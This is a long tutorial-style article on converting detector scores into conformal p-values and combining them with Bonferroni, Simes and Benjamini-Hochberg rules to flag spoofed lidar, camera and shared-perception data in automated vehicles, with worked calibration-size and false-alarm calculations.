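# Conformal p-values and multiple testing for flagging manipulated sensor data

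## The task of flagging manipulated sensor data

The perception system of an automated vehicle turns raw sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, including where other cars are, how fast they are moving and whether the light is red. Its usual sensors are cameras, radar and lidar, which fires laser pulses and measures distance by how long each echo takes to return. The rest of the driving system depends on this description. A prediction module estimates where each object will go next, a planning module decides when to brake or change lanes, and a controller carries out the decision. Someone who can falsify the readings can therefore change how the car drives without breaking into its software.

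One defence is a detector that runs alongside the perception system and flags inputs that look unlike ordinary data. Researchers have built many such detectors, and most output a score on their own scale. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching error rates to the output of almost any algorithm, can convert that score into a p-value by ranking it against scores from inputs known to be good. Multiple-testing rules then combine several p-values into one decision. This approach is attractive because it provably limits how often good inputs set off the alarm, but it does not guarantee that the alarm will catch any given share of attacks.

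### Ways of falsifying sensor data

A lidar will generally accept a light pulse that arrives with the right wavelength and timing. By aiming a laser at the sensor, an attacker can add points to the point cloud (the three-dimensional set of measurements that the lidar produces) or mask points that a real object would have returned. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) was the first security study of lidar-based perception. It found that crude spoofing did not work, because the fake points covered too narrow an angle for the object-detection network in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, to report an obstacle. When the researchers chose points that exploited the network's weaknesses, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time. In simulation, the fake obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept a waiting car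 stopped at an intersection. This makes designing a detector harder, because an attack can succeed with only a few well-placed points.

Attacks on cameras often alter the scene rather than the camera. A sticker on a traffic sign can make the recognition network misread the sign, and projected or infrared light can make it report an object that does not exist. The camera records the altered scene accurately, so a hardware check would find nothing wrong.

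Attackers can also exploit collaborative perception, in which vehicles share point clouds, intermediate features or finished detections so that each can detect objects in its own blind spots. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) identifies trust in this outside data as the weakness. A malicious participant only has to send a plausible false message to the ego vehicle, the car that receives the data and runs the detector, and doesn't need a laser or sticker.

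Evidence on how well such attacks work outside the laboratory is mixed, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that the survey tabulates, researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. Fusion matters because an object erased from the lidar data may still show up in the camera image. Attackers also struggle to sustain a false reading over consecutive frames, which tracking software requires before it registers an object, and to fake objects close to the car, where a real object would return dense and detailed data.

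These obstacles may not last. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack on sensor fusion that falsifies camera and lidar data together. The survey also leaves out attacks on messages between vehicles. Still, its findings explain why detection is worth attempting. An imprecise attack tends to leave traces that a detector can measure, such as a phantom car that flickers from frame to frame or an obstacle that appears in only one sensor's data.

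### Scores and hand-set thresholds

Such a measurement produces a detection score, a number computed from an input that is larger when the input looks less like ordinary data. The score might be the number of disagreements between camera and lidar, or the distance between a network's internal activations and those that clean images produce. Papers also call it a nonconformity score or a test statistic.

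Suppose an engineer has set an alarm to go off when a lidar scan scores above 7, and a new scan scores 7.3. The engineer knows that this scan is odder than one that scores 5, but very little else. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, observe that practitioners often pick such thresholds by intuition or by looking at plots, and then cannot say how often they will flag normal observations by mistake. A threshold of 7 has meaning only in relation to the scores the network produces, so after someone retrains the network, the same threshold may flag far more or far fewer clean scans.

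A vehicle's detector that checks ten scans a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly flags one clean scan in a thousand, it raises about 36 false alarms in that hour, and if it wrongly flags one in a hundred, it raises about 360. Both rates are too high if every alarm triggers the brakes, but an engineer has to know which one applies before starting to design the response.

The obvious way to set the threshold is to run the detector on clean recordings and choose the score that only 5% of them exceed. Many researchers do roughly this when they compare detectors. Conformal methods go slightly further, adding a small correction for the finite number of recordings and an exact statement of when, and in what sense, the measured rate applies to new data.

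A detector can also meet its overall limit on false alarms while flagging some kinds of normal data much more often than others. According to a technical report from DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, a detector with a single threshold may consistently misclassify rare kinds of normal data as anomalies. For example, a car could meet a 1% limit across all its driving and still flag nearly every scan taken in heavy snow.

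### The statistical vocabulary

The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, here that the new input comes from the same source as data known to be good. For a car, it might be that a lidar scan comes from the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as the clean recordings. The hypothesis does not involve attackers, so a detector may reject it because of a spoofing laser, a dirty lens or the first snow of the year, and determining the cause is a separate task.

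A calibration set consists of held-out benign inputs whose scores provide a reference for judging the scores of new inputs. It could contain 999 lidar scans that were not used to train the detector and that came from drives on which nobody interfered with the sensor.

A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a score at least as large as the one observed. The exact distribution of scores on clean data is unknown, so the conformal p-value uses the new score's rank among the calibration scores. It equals one plus the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score, divided by one plus the size of the calibration set. If four of the 999 clean scans score at least as high as the new scan, its p-value is 5/1000, or 0.005. This does not mean that the scan has a 0.5% chance of being clean, because that chance depends on how common attacks are, which the calculation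 leaves out. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) points out that a large p-value does not show that a scan is clean either. The scan may have been manipulated in a way that does not raise its score.

The false alarm probability, which statisticians call the type I error, is the chance that the detector flags a benign input. Under the assumptions below, a car that flags every scan with a p-value of 0.01 or less will flag a clean scan with a probability of at most 1%. Detection power is the chance that the detector flags a manipulated or otherwise anomalous input, such as a spoofed scan. Neither figure means much without the other, because a detector that flags everything has perfect power. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reports that its check on shared vehicle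 data caught 91.5% of attacks in simulation, with a false positive rate of 3%.

A detector's false alarm rate is easier to guarantee than its detection power. An engineer can collect thousands of clean drives and learn how the score behaves on them, but the attacker chooses the manipulated inputs, perhaps after the detector is already on the road. Magesh and colleagues state that without prior information about the possible anomalies, no theoretical guarantee of detection power is available. Reported power therefore applies only to the attacks that were tested.

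Conformal p-values rely on the assumption that the calibration data and the new input are exchangeable. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) call a set of variables exchangeable if every permutation of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from the same source meet this definition. If a clean new scan and the calibration scans are drawn at random from the same mix of drives, the new scan is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it lands in the top 1% about 1% of the time. If the new scan was taken at night and the calibration scans on sunny afternoons, its rank also depends on the difference in conditions. The assumption only has to hold for benign inputs, because the detector is meant to flag spoofed scans that break it.

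Sensor data often strain the exchangeability assumption, so some authors design their methods to allow for violations. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) sets a conformal alarm threshold for detecting false data about pedestrian movement in a city. The paper reports that seasonal drift in how people walk violates exchangeability, so its method keeps adjusting the threshold based on the observed error rate and treats the finite-sample bound as an ideal to aim for.

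### One input with several scores, or many inputs

The discussion so far has assumed one input and one score. Real detectors usually have several inputs or several scores, and the difference between these cases matters a great deal.

An engineer may want to know whether a single camera image is anomalous, given a dozen scores for it from different layers of a network. Each score has its own null hypothesis and p-value. The global null is the hypothesis that all of these null hypotheses are true, and rejecting it means flagging the image. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) treats the problem this way, as do Magesh and colleagues. The natural measure of error is the false alarm probability, since the detector makes only one decision, whether to flag the image.

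Alternatively, an engineer may have a day of recorded images and want to know which are anomalous. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) studies this selection problem and measures error by the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of benign inputs among those flagged, counted as zero when nothing is flagged. If a person has to review every flagged image, the FDR is the expected share of those reviews wasted on benign images.

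Most flagged images can be benign even when the false alarm probability is only 1%. For example, a detector might screen 10,000 images, of which 100 are manipulated, and flag each one whose p-value is at most 0.01. It will flag about 99 of the 9,900 benign images. If it also catches 80 of the manipulated ones, the reviewer receives about 179 images, of which roughly 55% are benign. That share would be higher if fewer of the 10,000 images were manipulated.

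The literature blurs the two questions partly because the same tool serves both. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) rule, which compares sorted p-values with a rising series of thresholds, can select images from a pile. It can also test the global null for a single image, which it rejects if it rejects any hypothesis for that image. The two error rates also coincide when every null hypothesis is true, as Magesh and colleagues point out. Any rejection is then a mistake, so the false share of rejections is one if the rule rejects anything and zero if it does not, and the average of that share, the FDR, equals the probability of a false alarm. If attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when a paper about single images reports "FDR control at 5%", which a reader might take to mean that 95% of alarms are real attacks.

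P-values for different images are dependent because they share a calibration set, and Bates and colleagues showed that the BH rule remains valid under this dependence. Using several scores per image adds a second source of dependence, the image itself, and Magesh and colleagues note that Bates and colleagues' proof does not cover it.

The global null can also concern a batch of inputs. In *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023) ask whether a data set contains any outliers, and how many, without having to identify them. This can succeed where selecting individual outliers fails, because many faint anomalies may together provide clear evidence even if none stands out. A fleet operator might establish that somebody tampered with part of a day's recordings but not be able to tell which part.

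### Where the methods come from

Conformal prediction reached its standard form in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer. Its original purpose was to put error bars on predictions. Given any method of guessing a label, it outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability. Shafer and Vovk stress that, under exchangeability, this guarantee holds for any data distribution and any measure of oddness. A poor measure makes the sets too large to be informative. Similarly, in anomaly detection the bound on false alarms holds for any score, but the power to detect anomalies depends entirely on the score. Much of this rests on old ideas, and *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) derives both conformal prediction and classical rank tests from a few basic facts about exchangeability.

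Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman, then at the University of Skövde in Sweden, applied the method to surveillance. Their *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance* (2011) proposed a detector for abnormal movement, and their follow-up, *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (2012), sets out the general algorithm with ships as a leading example. When a new track arrives, the algorithm computes a score for it and for every earlier track, forms a p-value from the ranks, and flags the new track if the p-value falls below a chosen level. If normal tracks are independent and come from one source, the long-run rate of false alarms should stay close to that level, a property Laxhammar and Falkman call "well-calibrated". They also warn that a badly chosen score may miss subtle but important anomalies.

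Rescoring the whole history for each new observation takes a lot of computation. The inductive version avoids this by fitting the score once and comparing every new input with the same held-out calibration set. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025), Laxhammar and Falkman proposed this version in 2015, and Cai and Koutsoukos later applied it to systems such as autonomous vehicles. Most current work uses it, but sharing the calibration set makes the p-values of different inputs dependent. Bates and colleagues studied how this affects multiple testing, which earlier conformal work on outliers had not examined. They resolved the question for the BH rule and also built p-values with a stronger guarantee, which holds with high probability for the particular calibration set an engineer has.

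### From score to decision

A detector of this kind first computes one or more detection scores from the incoming data. Only this step uses the scan or image, so if a manipulation leaves every score unchanged, no later step can detect it. The detector then ranks each score against the calibration set to obtain a conformal p-value. This puts different kinds of scores, such as a count of sensor disagreements and a distance inside a neural network, on the same scale.

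The detector next applies a test of the global null to combine several scores from one input, or a selection rule such as BH to handle many inputs. A single score from a single input needs no combining. The detector then compares the result with an error level that the engineer fixed in advance to decide whether to raise the alarm. The vehicle's designer must decide what should happen after an alarm. Magesh and colleagues suggest disregarding the suspect output and falling back on a safe action. The right error level depends on the consequences of taking that action when the input was clean.

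## Turning a detection score into a p-value

To get p-values from a detector, an engineer first splits a collection of benign inputs, such as lidar scans from clean drives, into a training set and a calibration set. The engineer uses the training set to build a score function, such as a neural network that learns what ordinary traffic looks like and gives higher scores to scans that depart from it. The engineer then freezes the function, runs it on the calibration set and stores the scores. The detector scores each new scan with the same function and counts how many of the stored scores are at least as large.

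In symbols, with n for the size of the calibration set, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1).

Suppose the calibration set has 999 scans and 12 of them score at least as high as the new one. The p-value is 13/1000, or 0.013. A detector that raises the alarm at p-values of 0.05 or less will flag this scan, and one that waits for 0.01 will not. (Some papers use scores that are small for odd inputs, and count the calibration scores that are no larger than the new one. Flipping the sign of the score turns one version into the other.)

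Testing a single score only requires comparing it with a threshold. With 999 calibration scores, the p-value is at most 0.01 exactly when no more than nine of them reach the new score, that is, when the new score exceeds the tenth largest. The car only has to store that tenth-largest score. If the supplier retrains the network, the engineer can rescore the calibration set to find the new threshold.

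Separating the calibration scans from the training scans matters because training usually lowers the scores of the training inputs. If the engineer ranked new scans against those scores, clean scans would look unusual and set off too many false alarms. Neither the calibration scans nor the new scans influenced the scoring function, so their scores are comparable. The split leaves fewer scans for training. However, the software package that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe lets a user calibrate an already trained detector, perhaps one already in service, on fresh benign data.

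### Why the p-value is valid

A p-value is valid if, for every t between 0 and 1, a benign input has at most probability t of receiving a p-value of t or less. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) obtain this property in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* as a special case of the classical permutation test, which compares a statistic with the values it would take if the data were reordered.

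The new score and the n calibration scores together form a list of n + 1 scores. The numerator of the p-value is the number of scores on this list that are at least as large as the new score, including the new score itself, which accounts for the one in the formula. If k is the whole part of (n + 1)t, then the p-value is at most t exactly when at most k scores on the list are at least as large as the new score.

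We call a score on the list extreme if at most k scores on the list, itself included, are at least as large as it is. There are never more than k extreme scores, because all of them are at least as large as the smallest extreme score, and by definition at most k scores are. If the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, every place on the list has the same chance of holding an extreme score. Since there are n + 1 places and at most k extreme scores, that chance is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than t.

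If no two scores are equal, exactly k of them are extreme and the chance is exactly k/(n + 1). The new score's rank is then uniform, so the p-value is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. In the example, a clean scan has exactly a 13 in 1000 chance of receiving a p-value of 0.013 or less.

### The added one and ties

Without the added one, the p-value would be the plain fraction of calibration scores that reach the new score, and clean scans could raise alarms more often than intended. The difference hardly matters for 12 out of 999, where the fraction is 0.0120 instead of 0.013, but it matters more for small calibration sets and strict alarm thresholds. With 100 calibration scans and a threshold of 0.01, the plain fraction raises an alarm if at most one calibration score reaches the new score. For a clean scan, the chance of this is 2/101, almost twice the intended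 rate. With the added one, the alarm goes off only if no calibration score reaches the new score, and the chance is 1/101. For a benign input, the plain fraction also has a positive probability of being zero, which a valid p-value can't have.

Ties are common when the score is a count. Suppose the score is the number of disagreements between camera and lidar, and among 999 clean scans 10 have more than five disagreements and 40 have exactly five. A new scan with five disagreements gets a p-value of 51/1000, just above an alarm level of 0.05. A scan with six gets at most 11/1000. The detector therefore flags only scans with six or more disagreements, which is about 1% of clean scans, although the engineer was willing to accept 5%. The p-value is still valid because the proof above covers ties, but it is conservative, which reduces detection power.

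Breaking ties at random removes the waste. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) studies a version in which the detector draws the p-value at random from an interval. The lower end is the number of calibration scores strictly above the new one, divided by n + 1, and the upper end is the ordinary p-value. In the example, the interval runs from 0.010 to 0.051, so a scan with five disagreements would set off the 5% alarm about 98% of the time. For benign inputs, the p-value is exactly uniform between 0 and 1, with or without ties.

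A randomized p-value can be invalid if it is computed from only the ordinary p-value and the calibration scores, because these don't show whether the new score tied with a calibration score or fell just below it. Deng and Fu show this for one natural method of randomizing. In their counterexample, with three calibration scores, a benign input receives a p-value of 0.75 or less with probability 0.763. Any random tie-breaking also poses a practical problem in a car, because the same scan might trigger the brakes in one run and not in the next.

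### Why any score will do

The proof assumes only that the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable. The scores are exchangeable if the inputs are and the score function is fixed beforehand. The proof therefore holds whether the function is an opaque deep network, a count of disagreements or a physical measurement, even if it is based on a badly wrong idea of what an attack looks like.

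Detection power depends on the score function. If the function returns 7 for every input, all scores tie, every p-value is 1, and the alarm never goes off. If it returns a random number, the p-values are uniform for attacks and clean scans alike, so an alarm set at the 5% level catches 5% of attacks.

Papers on anomaly detection often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, but it can be misleading when false alarms must be rare. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, construct two models of a score that both have an AUROC of 0.9. The formulas for these models imply that, at a false alarm probability of exactly 1%, one catches about 9% of anomalies and the other about 60%. The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, and most of those are far too loose for a car. An engineer choosing a score for a strict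 alarm should compare candidates at the false alarm rate the car will use.

The score can be any function that does not depend on the calibration set in a way that treats it differently from the new input. An engineer would violate this condition by trying twenty networks on the calibration scans and keeping the one with the lowest scores there. Even without retraining, the chosen network's calibration scores would be low partly because of the selection, which does not lower a new clean scan's score in the same way. Choosing the network with other data, and using the calibration set only once the choice is final, avoids this problem.

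### The smallest possible p-value

The count in the numerator cannot go below zero, so no conformal p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 999 calibration scans, even a spoofed scan that scores far above all of them gets a p-value of 1/1000. If the alarm level is set below 1/(n + 1), the detector never raises an alarm, so it meets its limit on false alarms but cannot detect any manipulation.

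An alarm at level t needs at least 1/t − 1 calibration inputs, which is 99 for a 1% alarm and 999 for a 0.1% alarm. A lidar detector that makes 36,000 checks an hour and may raise one false alarm an hour on average needs 35,999 calibration scans. If it may raise only one every hundred hours, it needs about 3.6 million. Consecutive scans from one drive resemble each other, so recording continuously for a few days does not really provide 3.6 million exchangeable scans. A detector that combines several scores or ranks a whole batch of inputs needs even more calibration data, because most rules for doing so compare the smallest p-values with only a fraction of the overall level.

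Meeting the minimum calibration size is not enough for a good detector either. With 999 calibration scans and an alarm at 0.001, a new scan must score higher than all of them to be flagged, so a single clean scan with an unusually high score can hide a large class of attacks. Hennhöfer and Preisach quantify the problem. Let u be the true chance that a benign input scores at least as high as the new one, and let n be the number of calibration inputs. The conformal p-value estimates u, and for small u its relative error is roughly 1/√(nu), where nu is the expected number of calibration scores above the new score. If u is 0.001 and n is 1000, nu is 1 and the typical error is as large as u itself. With 100,000 calibration inputs, nu is 100 and the error falls to about 10% of u.

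Random tie-breaking is one way around the floor of 1/(n + 1), because it gives a score above the whole calibration set a random p-value between 0 and 1/(n + 1). Deng and Fu simulated this with benign scores from a standard normal distribution and anomalous scores shifted up by 1.5 standard deviations. With one particular calibration set of 50, a 5% alarm caught 37.1% of anomalies using ordinary p-values and 41.9% using randomized ones, compared with 44.1% for a detector using the exact benign distribution. With 500 calibration scores, randomizing made almost no difference, because the gain comes from filling the gaps between possible p-values, which are small when n is large. Randomizing adds no information about the benign distribution, so it can't correct for an unrepresentative calibration sample.

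One can also fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores and compute the p-value from its tail. The package by Hennhöfer and colleagues offers this option, which can produce arbitrarily small p-values, but they warn that the finite-sample guarantee no longer applies. The package also has variants that train the detector many times on different parts of the data, so every benign input can serve for both training and calibration. This gives a finer grid of p-values from the same data. The guarantees for these variants depend on the method and are not equivalent to the exact guarantee for a clean split.

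### What one calibration set delivers

The validity guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over the random draw of both the new input and the calibration set. If many engineers each collected their own calibration set and tested one clean scan at the 5% level, on average at most 5% of them would see a false alarm.

In practice, an engineer has one calibration set and uses it for a long time. A carmaker might calibrate once and install the same threshold in every vehicle it sells. If the highest scores in that set happen to be low, the whole fleet will have too many false alarms until somebody recalibrates. In the simulation just described, 5.7% of benign inputs had p-values of 0.05 or less with the calibration set of 500, and 3.5% did with the set of 50. Neither figure contradicts the marginal guarantee, which is an average over calibration sets.

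Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how far the error rate for a single calibration set can be from the marginal guarantee for prediction sets, and Bates and colleagues extended the result to outlier detection. Assume that the inputs are independent and that the scores have a continuous distribution. For each calibration score, the probability that a fresh benign input would score higher is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Let a be the whole part of (n + 1)t. An alarm at level t goes off when the new score exceeds the a-th largest calibration score, so the false alarm probability for this calibration set is the a-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. It therefore follows the Beta(a, n + 1 − a) distribution. Its mean is a/(n + 1), in agreement with the marginal guarantee, and its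 variance is a(n + 1 − a) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

If the alarm threshold is 0.05 and there are 100 calibration inputs, a is 5 and the false alarm probability follows a Beta(5, 96) distribution, with a mean of 0.0495 and a standard deviation of 0.0215. About 44% of calibration sets give a false alarm probability above 5%, and one in ten gives more than 7.8%. With 1000 inputs, the distribution is Beta(50, 951), with a mean of 0.04995 and a standard deviation of 0.0069. The share of calibration sets that exceed 5% is slightly higher, at 48%, but they exceed it by less, and only one in ten gives more than 5.9%.

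The false alarm probability varies more, relative to its mean, for strict alarms, because fewer calibration scores lie above the threshold. With 1000 calibration inputs and an alarm at 0.001, a is 1 and the standard deviation is about as large as the mean. One calibration set in ten gives a false alarm probability above 0.0023. For the lidar detector, which makes 36,000 checks an hour, that would mean about 83 or more false alarms an hour instead of the planned 36.

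The Beta result needs independence, whereas the marginal guarantee needs only exchangeability. Suppose a recording contains 1000 scans, and the engineer shuffles them, calibrates on the first 999 and tests the last. The scans are exchangeable, so the marginal guarantee holds. But because the recording is fixed, the 999 calibration scans determine which scan is left, so the chance of a false alarm given the calibration set is either zero or one. Vovk shows that the bounds that follow from the Beta distribution remain safe when scores can tie, though they may then be too cautious.

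He also gives a simpler bound that needs no tables or software. With confidence 1 − δ, the false alarm probability exceeds the alarm level by no more than the square root of ln(1/δ)/(2n). For n = 1000 inputs, an alarm level of 0.05 and 90% confidence, the upper limit is 8.4%, compared with 5.9% from the exact calculation. Since the exact calculation takes one line of code, I see little reason to use the simpler bound except for rough planning.

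The marginal guarantee also averages over different kinds of benign input, so a detector can satisfy it and still flag nearly every scan taken in snow. Vovk's partial remedy is to sort inputs into categories in advance and rank each new input only against calibration inputs from its own category. The limit then holds within every category, but each category needs its own calibration set. A carmaker with only 60 clean scans from snowstorms could not get a p-value below 1/61 in a snowstorm. Making the categories so fine that each input has its own would not work either. Vovk proves, for prediction sets, that an exact guarantee for every individual input generally makes the sets uselessly large.

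### Searching for a stricter threshold

Because the Beta distribution is known exactly, an engineer can allow in advance for an unlucky calibration set. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) does this by lowering the alarm level until the false alarm probability stays within a target with a chosen confidence. The engineer picks the target α, say 5%, and the risk δ, say 10%, that the calibration set will lead to a false alarm probability above α.

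A binary search finds the largest rank l for which the false alarm probability exceeds α with chance at most δ. If an alarm goes off when the new score exceeds the l-th largest calibration score, its false alarm probability follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution. For each l, the search computes the value that this probability exceeds with chance δ. If that value is above α, the search tries a smaller l. Otherwise, it tries a larger one. The detector then compares ordinary conformal p-values with the stricter level l/(n + 1).

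Reehorst and Schniter illustrate the method with a target of 5%, a risk of 10% and three sizes of calibration set. The search gives the following figures for these cases.

| Calibration inputs | False alarm probability that one set in ten exceeds, alarm at 5% | Stricter alarm level | False alarm probability that one set in ten exceeds, stricter alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
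| 1,000 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

With 100 inputs the loss is considerable, partly because the ranks are coarse. The search selects rank 2 because rank 3 would give 5.2% in the last column, just missing the target. With 10,000 inputs the correction is hardly noticeable.

The minimum size of the calibration set also increases. For a false-alarm target of 0.1%, it rises from 999 inputs under the marginal guarantee to 2302 if the target must be met with 90% confidence. With fewer inputs, even the strictest possible alarm, which requires the new score to exceed every calibration score, can't provide that confidence.

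How much detection power this loses depends on the score. Reehorst and Schniter report detection rates for their own image detector, but those rates don't measure the loss, because they set the threshold from the false alarm rate on the test images and not by the search. As a rough estimate from the normal model in the simulation above, a detector with a 5% false alarm probability would catch about 44% of anomalies that score 1.5 standard deviations higher than benign inputs. At 4.1%, the level for 1000 calibration inputs, it would catch about 41%. This seems a small loss if the same calibration set is going to serve a whole fleet.

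### Adjusting every p-value

The search's guarantee holds only at a single alarm level that the engineer has chosen beforehand. Some procedures instead set the level based on the p-values. The BH rule, for example, uses a cutoff that depends on how many p-values are small. Such procedures need p-values that are valid at every level simultaneously.

Bates and colleagues construct p-values of this kind, which they call calibration-conditional. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chance that a benign input gets an adjusted p-value of t or less is at most t, for all t at once. In their illustration, many researchers each have a separate calibration set, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of them will have valid p-values.

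The construction starts from the n uniform numbers behind the Beta result. Sorted from smallest to largest, they are the actual false alarm probabilities at the alarm levels 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on. They cannot be observed, but their joint distribution depends only on n, so one can compute rising ceilings b₁, b₂, …, bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every sorted number is at most its ceiling. The detector then replaces a p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. If the ceilings hold, the new p-values are valid, because the chance that a benign input gets bᵢ or less is the i-th sorted number, which is at most bᵢ.

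Many series of ceilings would work, but since only small p-values set off alarms, it makes sense to keep the first few ceilings low and let the later ones be loose. Bates and colleagues derive such a series from a generalized Simes inequality. With 1000 calibration inputs and a δ of 0.1, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, a more familiar bound on the error of an empirical distribution, adds the same amount to every p-value. Here that amount is about 0.039, so no alarm would be possible at 1% or even 3%.

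Protection at every alarm level requires a stricter threshold and more calibration data than protection at one. With 1000 calibration inputs, a target of 5% and a δ of 0.1, the alarm goes off under the Simes ceilings only when the new score exceeds the 33rd largest calibration score. The threshold is the 41st largest under the threshold search and the 50th under the marginal guarantee. In the normal model, the Simes ceilings would reduce detection power to about 37%. They would need roughly 4600 calibration inputs for an alarm at 0.1%, twice as many as the search requires. The search is therefore the better choice for a detector with one score and one fixed alarm level.

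Bates and colleagues show that, with the Simes ceilings, the effective alarm level for a single test stays below about three quarters of the nominal level however large the calibration set becomes. They offer an alternative series whose conservatism vanishes as n grows, but its guarantee is only approximate for any finite n. Their third version takes the lower of the two ceilings at each rank and uses simulation to tune the result until all the ceilings hold simultaneously with the required probability. This takes a few seconds on a personal computer for 10,000 calibration inputs. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) proposes another series of ceilings that is tighter still and keeps a finite-sample guarantee.

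The Simes adjustment can severely reduce power when anomalies are rare and the detector has to find them in a large batch. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated batches of 1000 inputs in which anomalous scores were higher by three standard deviations, and applied the BH rule with a target FDR of 10%. With 1000 calibration inputs, the detector found 56% of the anomalies on average using ordinary conformal p-values, 5% using Simes-adjusted p-values with a δ of 0.2, and practically none with a δ of 0.1. With 5000 calibration inputs, it found 61% using ordinary p-values, 52% with a δ of 0.2, and 48% with a δ of 0.1. At the smaller calibration size, the FDR exceeded the target for 31% of calibration sets with ordinary p-values and for at most 2% with adjusted ones. An engineer who wants confidence that the FDR target holds for their own calibration set should probably plan for several thousand calibration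 inputs, because the adjusted detector is close to useless here with 1000.

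## Rules for combining several p-values from one input

A detector can compute several scores for the same lidar scan, such as the number of disagreements with the camera, the amount of flicker since the previous frame and a distance inside the object-detection network. Ranking each score against the calibration set gives one p-value per score, but the detector has to make one decision about the scan.

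The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever any p-value is 0.05 or less. This causes too many false alarms, because each score is another chance for a clean scan to look odd. For K independent scores, each with a false alarm probability of α, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^K. At α = 0.05, this is 14% for three scores and 43% for eleven. If no clean scan ever looks odd on two scores at once, the chance rises to Kα, or 15% for three scores. If the scores are identical, it stays at 5%. The right correction therefore depends on how the scores are related.

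### Dependence between scores

Scores computed from one scan tend to be dependent, because whatever is unusual about the scan can affect all of them. Rain scatters laser pulses, so a scan taken in rain may both flicker and be unlike the network's training data. Scores can also move in opposite directions. A scan with few points may be unlike the training data but have fewer points that could conflict with the camera image.

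Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that p-values for different inputs are positively dependent when they share a calibration set. This result does not extend to p-values from arbitrary scores of one input. For example, if an engineer included both a score and its negative, a scan that ranks high on one would rank low on the other.

Assuming independence makes alarms hard to interpret. Vovk, Wang and Wang (2020) explain in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* that a test that assumes independence may reject because the scores are dependent, even though the hypothesis of interest is true. In a car, that would be a false alarm on a clean scan. They therefore study universally valid rules, for which the combined p-value of a benign input is at most α with probability at most α, however the individual p-values depend on each other.

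### Bonferroni and Simes

Bonferroni's rule multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of scores:

combined p-value = K × smallest p-value.

The alarm goes off if any of the K p-values is at most α/K. For a benign input, each p-value has at most an α/K chance of being that small, so the false alarm probability is at most α, regardless of how the p-values depend on each other. With α = 0.05 and three independent scores, the false alarm probability is 4.9%. With three identical scores it is only 1.7%, and the detector loses power for no benefit.

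The rule also works with unequal shares. An engineer who trusts one score more than the other two could set the alarm level at 0.03 for that score and 0.01 for each of the others, as long as the shares do not depend on the scan.

Simes proposed a less cautious rule in 1986, which uses all the p-values. With the p-values sorted so that p₁ is the smallest, the formula is

combined p-value = the smallest of K × pₖ / k over the ranks k = 1, 2, …, K.

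The term for k = 1 is Bonferroni's result, so the Simes p-value is never larger than Bonferroni's. Suppose a scan has p-values of 0.020, 0.024 and 0.20. Bonferroni gives 3 × 0.020 = 0.060, which does not set off a 5% alarm. The three Simes terms are 0.060, 0.036 and 0.20, so the combined p-value is 0.036, which does set off the alarm. The Simes p-value is lower here because two scores are fairly extreme together.

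A detector that flags a scan "if BH rejects anything" is performing the Simes test. BH finds the largest rank k for which pₖ ≤ kα/K and rejects the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values, so it rejects something exactly when at least one rank satisfies this inequality. Multiplying both sides by K/k gives the equivalent condition that some Simes term is at most α. In the example, 0.020 exceeds its threshold of 0.0167, but 0.024 is below its threshold of 0.0333, so BH rejects both. The list of rejected hypotheses may help an engineer diagnose the problem, but the false alarm guarantee covers only whether the list is empty.

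For independent scores with continuous distributions, the Simes test has a false alarm probability of exactly α. The same holds for identical scores, because the smallest Simes term is then the common p-value. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) show in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* that, among a general class of rules based on sorted p-values, only Simes and its multiples have the same false alarm probability in both cases.

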